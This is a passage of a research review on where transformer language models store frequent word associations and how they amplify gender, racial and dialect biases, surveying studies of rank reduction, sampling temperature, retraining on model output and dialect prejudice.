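Chen and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer both contribute to the output, and all weights start at zero. Their explanation depends on how clearly each layer's gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights, points to the noise token.

At the last position, the feed-forward layer always receives the trigger's vector, so every sequence that continues with noise pushes the same weights in the same direction. In a batch of 512 sequences with α at 0.5, this happens about 256 times, give or take 11, which makes the signal very clear.

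The attention layer begins with equal weights, so it receives an average of the entire context. With N ordinary tokens that are equally likely, each makes up only about 1/N of this average, and the averages of two different sequences overlap by only about 1/N. What the layer learns from one sequence therefore carries over weakly to the next. After one training step, the noise token's lead over its strongest rival is approximately

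$$\Delta_{\text{feed-forward}} \approx \eta_f\,\alpha \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{attention}} \approx \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N}$$

where η_f and η_v are the learning rates of the two layers. If the rates are equal and N is 65, the feed-forward layer's contribution is 65 times as large.

A higher learning rate for attention could make up for the smaller signal, but it would also magnify the random error. According to the theorem, the number of sequences needed for a reliable signal grows in proportion to N for attention, but only with the logarithm of N for the feed-forward layer. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so the difference would be large if the result held for real models, but the proof covers only one step of a very simple model.

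Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise token, the remaining errors train attention to find the answer. Chen and colleagues derive this too, but they note that their derivation needs the noise token to be rarer in the text than the ordinary tokens, and that the result reverses if it is more common. In their data, "#" is the token that most often follows "q", but it is rare overall because it appears only after the trigger. In English, "the" often follows "in" and is also the most common word. This derivation therefore gives no reason to expect attention to avoid "the", although the separate theory of Tian and colleagues does.

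### "Madrid is located in"

To look for the same division in trained language models, Chen and colleagues used rank reduction, which Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, had introduced as a way to improve a finished model. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{T} + \dots$$

Each component responds to one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u. Its strength is σ, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. Rank reduction keeps the strongest components and deletes the rest, without further training.

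Chen and colleagues gave Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in". They then kept only 1.25% of the maximum number of components in the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer, and compared the probabilities of the next word:

| Next word | Full model | After rank reduction |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

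The model must already have linked Madrid to Spain, because deleting components cannot add that information. The full model could also produce "Spain" if the prompt ended in "the country of". When the prompt ended in "in", it continued with "the north of Spain", which is fluent but wrong, since Madrid is in the centre. The deleted components had made "the" and "a" more likely, because these words often follow "in" whatever the sentence is about. Here, that common pattern competed with a fact stored in the model.

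The order of learning matched that in the artificial task. Pythia-1B predicted "the" with high probability from about step 10. On 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", it favoured "the" until about step 1,000, and "Mary" became the more likely prediction only after step 2,000. At step 14,000, rank reduction made the correct name 12.3 times as likely as "the", up from 2.3 times.

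Sharma and colleagues had found a similar effect in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Reducing one late feed-forward matrix raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%. Most of the gain was on facts that are rare in the training data. Before the reduction, the model had mostly answered the newly corrected questions with words such as "the" and "of". Reducing attention matrices did little harm and brought much smaller gains. If frequent words displace rare facts, the effect should be worst for people and places that seldom appear in text, but Sharma and colleagues did not compare social groups.

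Both teams searched for the layer and the amount of reduction that worked best. Their results show where deletion helps, but a model may also store frequent pairs elsewhere. The deletions also lowered accuracy in some tests. On a set of school mathematics problems, rank reduction raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt included one worked example. With the usual eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%.

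In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a small set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions when every other weight, apart from the embeddings and normalisation, is set to zero. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights were enough to reach a correlation of 0.959 with true bigram predictions. Of these, 82.1% were in feed-forward layers, with the largest share in the first one. The other 17.9% were in attention layers, with 11.6% in the matrices that transform the information and 6.3% in the query and key matrices that set the attention weights.

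The model depends heavily on this small set. When Chang and Bergen deleted it, the model produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent word, while deleting a random set of the same size had almost no effect. This dependence may explain why rank reduction located frequent associations in late layers and this search located them in the first. Sharma and colleagues found that reducing early feed-forward layers harms a model, so a search for reductions that improve it would miss associations stored there.

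The search also favoured the first feed-forward layer in an untrained model with random weights. This weakens the evidence about location, because part of the pattern comes from the architecture and the search method rather than from anything the model learned. However, Chang and Bergen found that the sets from untrained models reproduced bigrams less well than those from trained models.

### Attention can store associations when it has to

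Transformers can learn frequent pairs without feed-forward layers. Chen and colleagues also studied a model without these layers and found the noise association in the attention layer's value matrix.

In the smallest version, with two ordinary tokens and one noise token, the matrix has two components. The stronger one separates the two ordinary tokens, and the weaker one raises the noise token's score whichever ordinary token is the input. Chen and colleagues prove that the full matrix keeps predicting noise with probability α, for α between 0.2 and 0.4. If they keep only the stronger component, the probability of noise tends to zero as training continues. The noise association therefore takes up a single component, or rank-one subspace. They say the proof extends easily to more tokens.

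The separation was less clean in a full two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Keeping 5% of the components of one first-layer attention matrix improved the predictions only a little, and keeping 1% ruined them. Im and colleagues' model also lacks feed-forward layers and likewise stores its bigram statistics in the output and value matrices.

An attention layer's value matrix does not help set its attention weights, so the layer can store a frequent pair even if those weights do not favour it. Dong (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained transformers whose query and key matrices stayed at their random starting values. These models still performed competitively at predicting text. From this and a variant with completely random attention scores, Dong concludes that attention is largely responsible for reasoning over the context, and that feed-forward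 layers work with attention to memorise knowledge.

### Word frequency near the output

A model can also favor common words without having learned any link between two words. If it can't use the context, its best prediction is the unigram distribution, which gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, observed this behavior in translation models, which output nearly the same distribution for every context after a few hundred training updates.

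A model could store a preference for common words in the final layer's bias parameters, which are constants that raise or lower each word's score in every context. Meister and colleagues found that training hardly moved these constants from their starting values, so the models must have stored word frequency in other weights. When they set the constants to the logarithm of each word's frequency before training, translation was as good or better on five of six datasets, and the remaining weights no longer favoured common words.

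Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found part of the preference one step earlier, in the normalisation that rescales the final vector. In GPT-2, this step also adds a learned vector b, and the output layer then takes a dot product with each word's embedding w. The score of word i is

$$\text{score}_i = \hat{x} \cdot w_i + b \cdot w_i$$

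where x̂ is the rescaled vector without b. The last term does not depend on the context at all. In the smallest GPT-2 its rank correlation with word frequency was 0.78, so here a bias parameter in the technical sense does produce a frequency bias.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how far GPT-2 models' average predictions were from the word frequencies in their training text, on a scale where zero means identical. The distance was 0.14 in both the smallest model and the two largest. Removing b raised it to 0.83 in the smallest but only to 0.17 in the two largest, so most of the larger models' preference for frequent words must come from other weights.

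Frequency affects the input embeddings too. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that late in training, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare ones in Pythia and SmolLM2, with a correlation of about −0.5. The relationship was weak or absent in EuroBERT, possibly because its developers balanced the languages in its training data.

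### Associations with a subject

A stereotype is more complicated than a bigram such as "in the" because it can link words that are far apart. In "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", "lazy" is associated with "Italy", several words earlier, while the preceding word, "of", gives little reason to expect it. Chen and colleagues limit "distributional associations" to predictions that depend on the last token, and class the link from Madrid to Spain as reasoning over the context. Under this definition, the link from Italy to "lazy" would also be reasoning, even if a model learned it purely from frequent co-occurrence. Research on factual recall is therefore a closer comparison for stereotypes than research on bigrams.

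Early work on GPT models located factual recall mainly in feed-forward layers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) checked this in 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they took 100 facts that it completed correctly and added random noise to the subject's embedding to make the correct answer less likely. They then restored the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at the subject's last token and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered.

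In the GPT and LLaMA families, early feed-forward layers had the largest effect, although early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large. In Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention layers also had a strong effect. DeepSeek's smaller models behaved like the family they were built on, which was LLaMA for one model and Qwen for the rest.

A different test pointed to feed-forward layers instead. Choe and colleagues restored the model's internal state but left one layer's output damaged, to see how much of the recovery depended on that layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, damaging the most important attention layer reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important feed-forward layer. They argue that this test underestimates attention's role because information can bypass a single damaged layer.

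They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last token of the subject. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. This is close to a direct test of co-occurrence because it counts any word that often appears with the subject, not just the correct fact. Blocking early attention greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models and in LLaMA-3.2-3B, though one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

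This does not prove that attention stores the associations in those models. Many names consist of several tokens, and attention must combine them at the last one. If it cannot, the model may fail because it lacks the full name, regardless of where it stores information about the subject. Choe and colleagues suggest that how a model splits names into tokens may contribute to the differences, but they leave the cause open. The location is uncertain even in GPT models. Sharma and colleagues note that Hase and colleagues (2023) could change some of the same facts by editing various layers.

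The most likely explanation of the Italian example in GPT and LLaMA models is that early feed-forward layers add what the training text associates with "Italy" to that word's vector. Attention then carries this information to the position where the model chooses between "lazy" and "diligent", and the attention weights affect how much arrives. In Qwen models, attention layers may also hold part of the association. This explanation is based on findings about facts and common phrases, so patching experiments on stereotypes are still needed to test it.

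## Do models amplify the associations in their data or only copy them?

A model that has stored a link between "Italy" and "lazy" could use it exactly as often as its training text does. That would be copying. Bias amplification means that an association is stronger in a model's output than in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the usual way of measuring it. They express the association between a description o and a group g as a share:

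$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Here c(o,g) is the number of times that o and g occur together, and the sum runs over all groups. Amplification is the share in the output minus the share in the data:

$$A(o,g) = b_{\text{output}}(o,g) - b_{\text{data}}(o,g)$$

If women account for 70% of the nurses in a corpus and 84% of the nurses in a model's output, the amplification is 14 percentage points. An amplification of zero means the model copies the skew, which may still be undesirable.

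Averaging the change in women's share across occupations can hide amplification, because increases in some occupations cancel decreases in others. Suppose women's share of engineers falls from 25% in the data to 10% in the output, while their share of nurses, already a majority, rises by 14 points. On average, women's share has changed by only −0.5 points, although the imbalance has grown by 14.5 points. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the group that is over-represented in the data for each description.

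### Three places where a skew can grow

A skew can grow in the probabilities a model learns, in the step that turns those probabilities into text, or in later training on model-written text.

Suppose "she" follows "the nurse said" in 70% of cases in the training text, and "he" follows in the other 30%. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, its average loss at this position is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

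When the true frequency is 0.70, the loss is 0.611 at a predicted probability of 0.70 and 0.672 at 0.84. Training that lowers the loss therefore pushes an exaggerated probability back towards 0.70. A model whose probabilities match the true frequencies is calibrated. If a model's learned probabilities exaggerate a skew, there must be another cause, such as unfinished training or a failure to tell similar contexts apart.

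The second step can amplify a skew even in a calibrated model. Developers often sample at a "temperature" T below 1, which makes likely words more likely. With only two options, the new probability of "she" is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, so 0.70 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

| How the system picks the next word | Share of "she" |
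|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.70 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Always taking the likeliest word | 1.00 |

The methods in the last three rows amplify the skew even when the learned probabilities are correct. Other sampling rules amplify it only when it passes a threshold. Top-p sampling at 0.9, for example, adds words from most to least likely until their total probability reaches 0.9, then drops the rest. It leaves a 70:30 split unchanged, but if "she" has a probability of 0.92, it removes "he".

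Classifiers have the same problem, because they usually have to give a single answer. A classifier whose only information about someone is that they are a nurse is right most often if it always answers "woman".

### Early evidence from image models

Zhao and colleagues first measured amplification in image recognition. Their main dataset consists of photographs labeled with the activity and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training photographs of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions for new photographs.

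Amplification averaged 5.0 points across 212 activities, though only 45.75% of them showed any. Activities in which one gender had more than 70% of the training examples averaged 7.2 points. In a second task, which involved 66 kinds of objects, the average amplification was 3.6 points.

These models had no attention layers. They also picked the most probable combination of labels for each photograph, which may have caused some of the amplification. Without retraining the models, Zhao and colleagues required the gender ratio in the predictions for each activity to stay close to the ratio in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

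Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created the skew themselves in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* so that they could control it. They randomly divided the classes in an image collection into a positive and a negative half, and formed two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. In one experiment, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion helped predict whether an image was positive or negative, though not reliably.

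Hall and colleagues' networks, which also had no attention, amplified the skew most strongly early in training. Amplification then declined as accuracy improved, and rose slightly again at the end. They explain this by inversion being easier to detect than the objects, so a network uses inversion first and learns to recognise the objects more slowly. When they swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the objects formed the groups, the early predictions were less skewed than the data.

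They also blended two pictures, one that determined the group and one that determined the class. The networks reduced the skew when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was clearly more visible than the class picture.

Amplification also depended on network size, and was lowest at a medium size. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks have to rely on easy clues, while large ones have room to learn the group as well as the class and use both to become more confident. Amplification was also lowest when weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, was set to nearly three times the value that gave the best accuracy. Developers may therefore have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification.

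These experiments show that amplification doesn't require attention, and they may also suggest where to look for it in language models. A nationality is often a single token, while the evidence that a person is diligent may be spread over several paragraphs. If a language model also learns the easier signal first, it could rely on nationality before it learns to use the rest of the text. But Hall and colleagues did not test language models. Their measure also uses the network's final answers, so it combines errors in the learned probabilities with the effect of choosing a single answer.

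### When the prompts do not match the training data

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, question whether amplification of this kind is always real. They compared the captioned images in Stable Diffusion's training data with images the model generated from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Across 62 occupations, the gender ratio was on average 12.57 percentage points further from 50% in the generated images than in the training images.

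But the test prompts never mention gender, while nearly 60% of the training captions did, more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Captions mentioned the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The fair comparison is therefore with training images whose captions don't mention gender. For engineers, women appeared in 10% of those images and 10% of the generated ones. A comparison with all the training images of engineers, where the share was 25%, would suggest strong amplification.

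Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison progressively closer:

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |

When the training captions were used as prompts, the amplification fell to 0.68 points. Many of these captions state the gender, which makes copying easy. For the captions that don't state it, the amplification was 2.05 points.

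Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing a specific kind of prompt with a much broader set of training examples. The remainder was small but statistically significant, so the model slightly exaggerated the skew.

Text corpora can cause the same problem. Writers may mention that a nurse is a man because it is unusual, which raises the share of men among all mentions of nurses. A model could correctly learn that "the nurse said" is usually followed by "she" and still appear to amplify the association relative to the corpus average.

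### Comparing language models with their corpora

Comparing a model's associations with those in its data requires access to the training text, which few developers publish. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used OLMo 7B, an open model, and its public training corpus, Dolma, which has about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and looked for gendered words in the same sentences as the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones.

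They then had the model write about each occupation, using 23 prompts and four sampling settings. They did the same with two later versions of the model. The SFT version was further trained on example answers to instructions, and the Instruct version was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This produced more than three million responses.

| | Change in women's share from the corpus | Average distance from an even split |
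|---|---|---|
| Corpus | n/a | 0.25 |
| Base model | −8.5 points | 0.35 |
| SFT | +10.5 points | 0.21 |
| Instruct | +27.1 points | 0.25 |

The corpus already favoured men, and the base model favoured them even more. The Instruct version shifted so far towards women that it over-represented them in most occupations, and its average distance from an even split was the same as the corpus's. It increased women's share least in construction and repair work, so part of the stereotype about men's jobs remained.

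Thaler and colleagues found that the later training data may explain these changes. In the example answers, 39% of the gendered associations with occupations were female. In the preference data, the preferred answers were more balanced than the rejected ones. But preference training does not always reduce bias. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) found that such training amplified bias against transgender and non-binary people in some models and countered it in others.

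In Thaler and colleagues' study, the sampling setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This is compatible with the nurse example, because occupations differ so much that a shift of a few points within each one is a small part of the total variation. A lower temperature also raises women's share in some occupations and reduces it in others. Still, the small effect suggests that the base model's shift towards men came mainly from its learned probabilities or from the way the study measured them.

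Differences in measurement could account for some of the amplification. For the corpus, the formula counts every gendered word in a text that mentions the occupation. For the model's responses, Thaler and colleagues discarded any text that contained both male and female words, and they describe this filter only for the responses. Suppose every text has two gendered words, and each is independently female with a probability of 25%. Counting words gives a female share of 25%. Discarding the mixed texts leaves the 6.25% of texts that are all female and the 56.25% that are all male, so the female share falls to 10%.

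In real text, the gendered words often refer to the same person, which makes the effect smaller, but the effect still resembles amplification. The filter cannot explain why the later versions wrote more about women in occupations where men are the majority. The change in prompts might have contributed, because the base model completed sentences such as "The nurse went to", while the later versions answered requests to describe a person.

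The prompts also differed from the corpus in the way Seshadri and colleagues describe. A sentence such as "She was the only engineer on the team" adds to women's share in the corpus but has little in common with the neutral prompt "The engineer works". The evidence therefore only suggests that OLMo's base model amplifies the skew, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

### An audit of a clinical model

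In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested ClinicalBERT, a masked language model trained on hospital notes. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from such notes and compared the probabilities of words such as "refused", "agitated" and "agreed" with those for a white man. Of the 32 statistically significant differences, 21 (65.6%) contradicted the associations in the corpus. For Black patients, the share was 80%. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of its bias itself rather than inheriting it from the data.

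The audit counts a difference as amplification when it has the opposite sign in the model and the corpus. For example, "refused" occurred 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about white patients, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Amplification usually means a larger difference in the same direction as the corpus, which the audit would have classed as "reflection". Its 65.6% therefore measures how often the model reverses differences in the corpus, not how often it exaggerates them.

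The audit's corpus measurements also don't closely match what the model learned from. The audit took each patient's race from hospital records and counted words across all the notes for each racial group. The model was trained only on the notes, so it could learn a link between "Black" and "refused" only where the text itself indicated the patient's race. Soetan acknowledges that the inserted descriptions may be rare in the notes and that the word counts ignore context.

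Some of the counts appear to be tiny. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, and every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17. This suggests samples of about 2,100 and 2,400 tokens, in which a single occurrence of a word would produce those rates. By the same arithmetic, the rate of "agitated" for Black patients, 4.62, rests on about six occurrences. With one fewer, it would have fallen below the rate for white patients, 4.38, and the result would have been a reflection instead of a contradiction.

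The reporting also has problems. The detailed tables list only 17 significant findings, and the main text and appendix contradict each other on whether the rate for "compliance" is higher for Black or white patients.

Even a reliable contradiction between the model and the hospital notes would not prove that the model generated the bias. ClinicalBERT started from BERT, which had already been trained on general text, so an association absent from the notes could have come from that text. The audit is evidence that the model's associations differ from simple word counts, but it gives little reason to think that the model amplifies the associations in its data.

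### Frequent facts that displace rare ones

Experiments in which the right answer is always available from the prompt provide a clearer case of amplification in learned probabilities. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies errors such as naming Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, where the model responds to "North Korea" and neglects "singer". *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) describes such cases as a competition between dominant and subordinate knowledge that share the same background.

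Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements in two sets. The statements in both sets share most of their words, but one distinctive part determines the correct continuation. For example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". One set is more frequent than the other by a ratio P, which ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. They then measured how often the model gave the frequent set's answer to a prompt from the rare set, relative to how often it gave that answer correctly. The error rate R followed a logarithmic rule:

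$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

with α and P_c as constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The rule can hold only over a limited range, because a rate cannot grow forever.

A model can amplify an association even when every training statement is true. If frequent statements outnumber rare ones 10 to 1, the frequent answer is correct for 10 out of 11 statements, or 91%. If the model also gives that answer for half of the rare prompts, the answer's share of the output rises to 95%. All the errors fall on the rare cases. If the same thing happens with associations about people, a model could write "he" about an engineer whom the prompt has already described as a woman.

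The error rate also rose when the distinctive part was short compared with the shared part, and when the model was larger. The effect of model size is surprising because larger models usually make fewer factual errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and merge rare patterns into common ones. Hall and colleagues also found more amplification in their largest networks, though they studied a different kind of model and explained the result differently.

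The model may still contain the rare fact. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that hides parts of a prompt, measures how the next-word probabilities change, and strengthens the influence of the neglected part. The method improved factual accuracy by 27.9% on their own test set without further training. Rank reduction likewise led the model to produce "Spain" in the sentence about Madrid.

### Why attention could favour popular items

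Han and colleagues offer a theory that identifies attention as the cause of amplification, which none of these results does. It covers recommender systems that predict a user's next item from the items the user has already clicked, watched or bought. For a single attention head, they define an item's exposure, M, as the total attention on all its positions in the user's history, and its popularity, p, as the fraction of positions in that history that it occupies. The counting effect alone would make M and p equal.

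Every position with the same item has the same key vector, and all the key vectors are equal at the start. At each training step, the user's actual next choice is the target, and the update moves attention towards it. Early in training, the average change to the key vector of item h is

$$\Delta\mu_h \approx \frac{\eta\,p_h}{\sqrt{d}}\,(w_h - \bar{w})$$

where η is the learning rate, d the length of the vectors, w_h the average query when h is the correct answer, and w̄ the average of all queries. The popularity p_h enters because a popular item is the correct answer more often and so pulls attention towards itself at more training steps. This is the popular item's early advantage.

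Han and colleagues prove that after N steps, the ratio of exposure between items h and k exceeds the ratio of their popularity by a factor of at least

$$\exp\left(\frac{\eta N}{d}\Big[p_h\,q\cdot(w_h-\bar{w}) - p_k\,q\cdot(w_k-\bar{w})\Big] - r\right)$$

Here q is the current query, and r allows for the effects of later training. The products with q measure how well each item fits the current situation.

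Suppose the items have popularities of 0.2 and 0.1 and fit equally well, so that ηN/d times the fit is 5 for both. If r is negligible, the exponent is 5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.5, and the factor is about 1.65. The first item is twice as popular as the second but gets at least 3.3 times the exposure. If the rarer item fits more than twice as well, however, the exponent becomes negative and the formula no longer guarantees amplification.

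The theory relies on strong assumptions. It treats training examples as independent and lets only the key vectors change. It also assumes that training minimises −log M for the correct item, which directly rewards attention to that item, instead of the usual prediction loss. Most importantly, Han and colleagues assume that later training does not fully undo the early advantage. They cite other work that makes this plausible but say a general proof is difficult. Without this assumption, the formula describes a stage of training, not the finished model.

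The setup also gives attention an early advantage that it may not have in a language model, because attention learns last in Im and colleagues' theory and moves away from widespread tokens in Tian and colleagues' proof. Han and colleagues leave out feed-forward layers, which they say could weaken or strengthen the effect, and they report no experiments. Their result shows how attention could amplify popularity but doesn't establish that this happens in a trained language model.

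### Retraining on a model's own output

Han and colleagues also analyse what happens when users follow a system's recommendations and the developer retrains it on the resulting choices. Each round of data contains some independent human choices and some that come from the previous version of the model. The new model learns the frequencies in this mixture exactly. They measure concentration by

$$S = \sum_k p_k^2$$

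which is the probability that two independent recommendations are the same. They prove that its expected value rises as the rounds continue.

In this setup the rise comes from chance. Each item's expected share remains equal to its share among human choices, but random deviations in one round carry over to the next, so the amount of data matters a great deal. Suppose ten items are equally popular, so S starts at 0.100, and each round has 200 choices, all of them human in the first round. S levels off at about 0.106 if half of the choices in later rounds come from the model, and at about 0.123 if 90% do. With no new human choices, S approaches 1, where only one item is left.

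Han and colleagues warn that rare items can disappear first, although their theorem covers only concentration. Simple arithmetic supports the warning, since an item with a 1% share is missing from about 13% of samples of 200 choices, while one with a 10% share is almost never missing. But a missing item can come back as long as some of the data comes from humans.

If the system also sharpens its output, the drift has a direction. In the nurse example, "she" has a probability of 0.70 in human text, and the model writes at a temperature of 0.5. A second model trained only on the first one's output would learn a probability of 0.84 and, at the same temperature, write "she" about 97% of the time. If half of each new training set is human text, the learned probability still rises, but it settles at about 0.83. Each model in this series is perfectly calibrated to its own training data.

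## Which groups and dialects do models rank lower, and does frequency explain it?

A language model can rate people lower because of how they write, even if the text never mentions race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) by giving models the same message in two dialects. One message began "I be so happy when I wake up" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up" in standard American English.

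### The same message in two dialects

The method comes from sociolinguistics, where people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation, and a second collection in which the meanings did not match. For n matched pairs, the association of adjective x with the dialect is

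$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{dialect text } i)}{p(x \mid \text{standard text } i)}$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.003 after the dialect version and 0.002 after the standard one, the pair contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An adjective doesn't score higher just for being common, because its frequency raises both probabilities and cancels out in their ratio. The score therefore avoids the problem with the Italian sentence pair, where a difference could be due to the word "lazy" alone.

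The team tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In GPT-2, the adjectives most strongly linked to the dialect were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4's list was "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead of using the dialect, GPT-4's top five were all positive and included "intelligent" and "brilliant". A test that names the group can therefore miss a bias that appears when the prompt uses the dialect.

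The models also linked speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. A preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was an unrelated tweet by the defendant. The models chose conviction for 68.7% of the dialect texts and 62.1% of the standard ones. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with dialect texts and 22.8% with standard ones.

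Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. But the human studies, which go back to 1933, asked people explicitly about African Americans, while the models judged tweets written in a dialect. People might have given more negative answers if they had judged the tweets.

### Side-by-side comparison

These models saw one text at a time, whereas a system that ranks job applicants may compare several. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs to LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and articulation. They rated the two versions either separately or together in one prompt. The size of the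 gap is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of (standard score} - \text{dialect score)}}{\text{standard deviation of these differences}}$$

All three models gave the standard versions higher scores on the positive traits and lower scores on the negative ones when they rated each version separately. The gap was moderate for articulation, at about 0.59 to 0.69, and below 0.2 for determination. The gap widened on most traits when the models rated both versions together, and it grew most in DeepSeek-V3, by 52% on average.

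Dialect frequency in the training text cannot explain this increase, because each model received the same tweets in both conditions and only the prompt changed. When two texts have the same meaning, dialect is the main difference between them, so asking for two scores may itself lead the model to give different ones.

Labelling the dialects widened the gap further in DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model when they rated the tweets side by side, but narrowed it in DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.1-8B when they rated each tweet separately. Other LLaMA versions also favoured standard English, but showing them the tweets together did not consistently widen the gap.

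Kondapally and colleagues then trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each dialect tweet the same score it had given the standard version. In side-by-side ratings, the training narrowed the gap on four traits and widened it on eight.

The models in this study rated the tweets, not the people who wrote them. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions and may have made other improvements besides changing the dialect, which could explain part of the gap in articulation. The same tweets make up half of Hofmann and colleagues' evidence.

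### Straattaal in newer models

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in Dutch. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that young people in cities use, with words from languages such as Sranan, Papiamento and English. "Doekoe" (money), for example, comes from Sranan.

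In one task, the models had to assign each of 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, such as "Mohamed" and "Thomas". A score of 1 means that all the Straattaal words went to the name associated with a migration background and all the standard words to the other name. Zero means no pattern. In another task, the models rated each variety from 0 to 100 on several scales. The last two columns show how much lower Straattaal's ratings were than those of standard Dutch:

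| Model | Word and name score | Social class | Overall evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.87 | 45.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 44.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.67 | 52.1 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 51.9 | 12.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.48 | 40.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.41 | 43.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.05 | −10.0 | −9.5 |

Some of the newest and largest models had the strongest associations between words and names. Size alone does not explain the order, since the smaller Gemma model scored higher than the larger one.

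The class ratings are closer to a ranking than the word task scores are, and six of the seven models placed Straattaal at least 40 points below standard Dutch. A high score in the word task does not by itself show a low ranking, because Straattaal developed among migrants and their children and the task allowed only two answers. Forty Dutch speakers who did a shorter version of the task scored 0.84.

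Dutch participants rated Straattaal 44 points below standard Dutch, and most models' overall ratings were much less negative. But the models' averages include prompts that told them to answer as a Straattaal speaker, and with those prompts every model rated Straattaal above standard Dutch. Without that instruction, the models were less favourable to Straattaal than their averages suggest.

### Names in hiring

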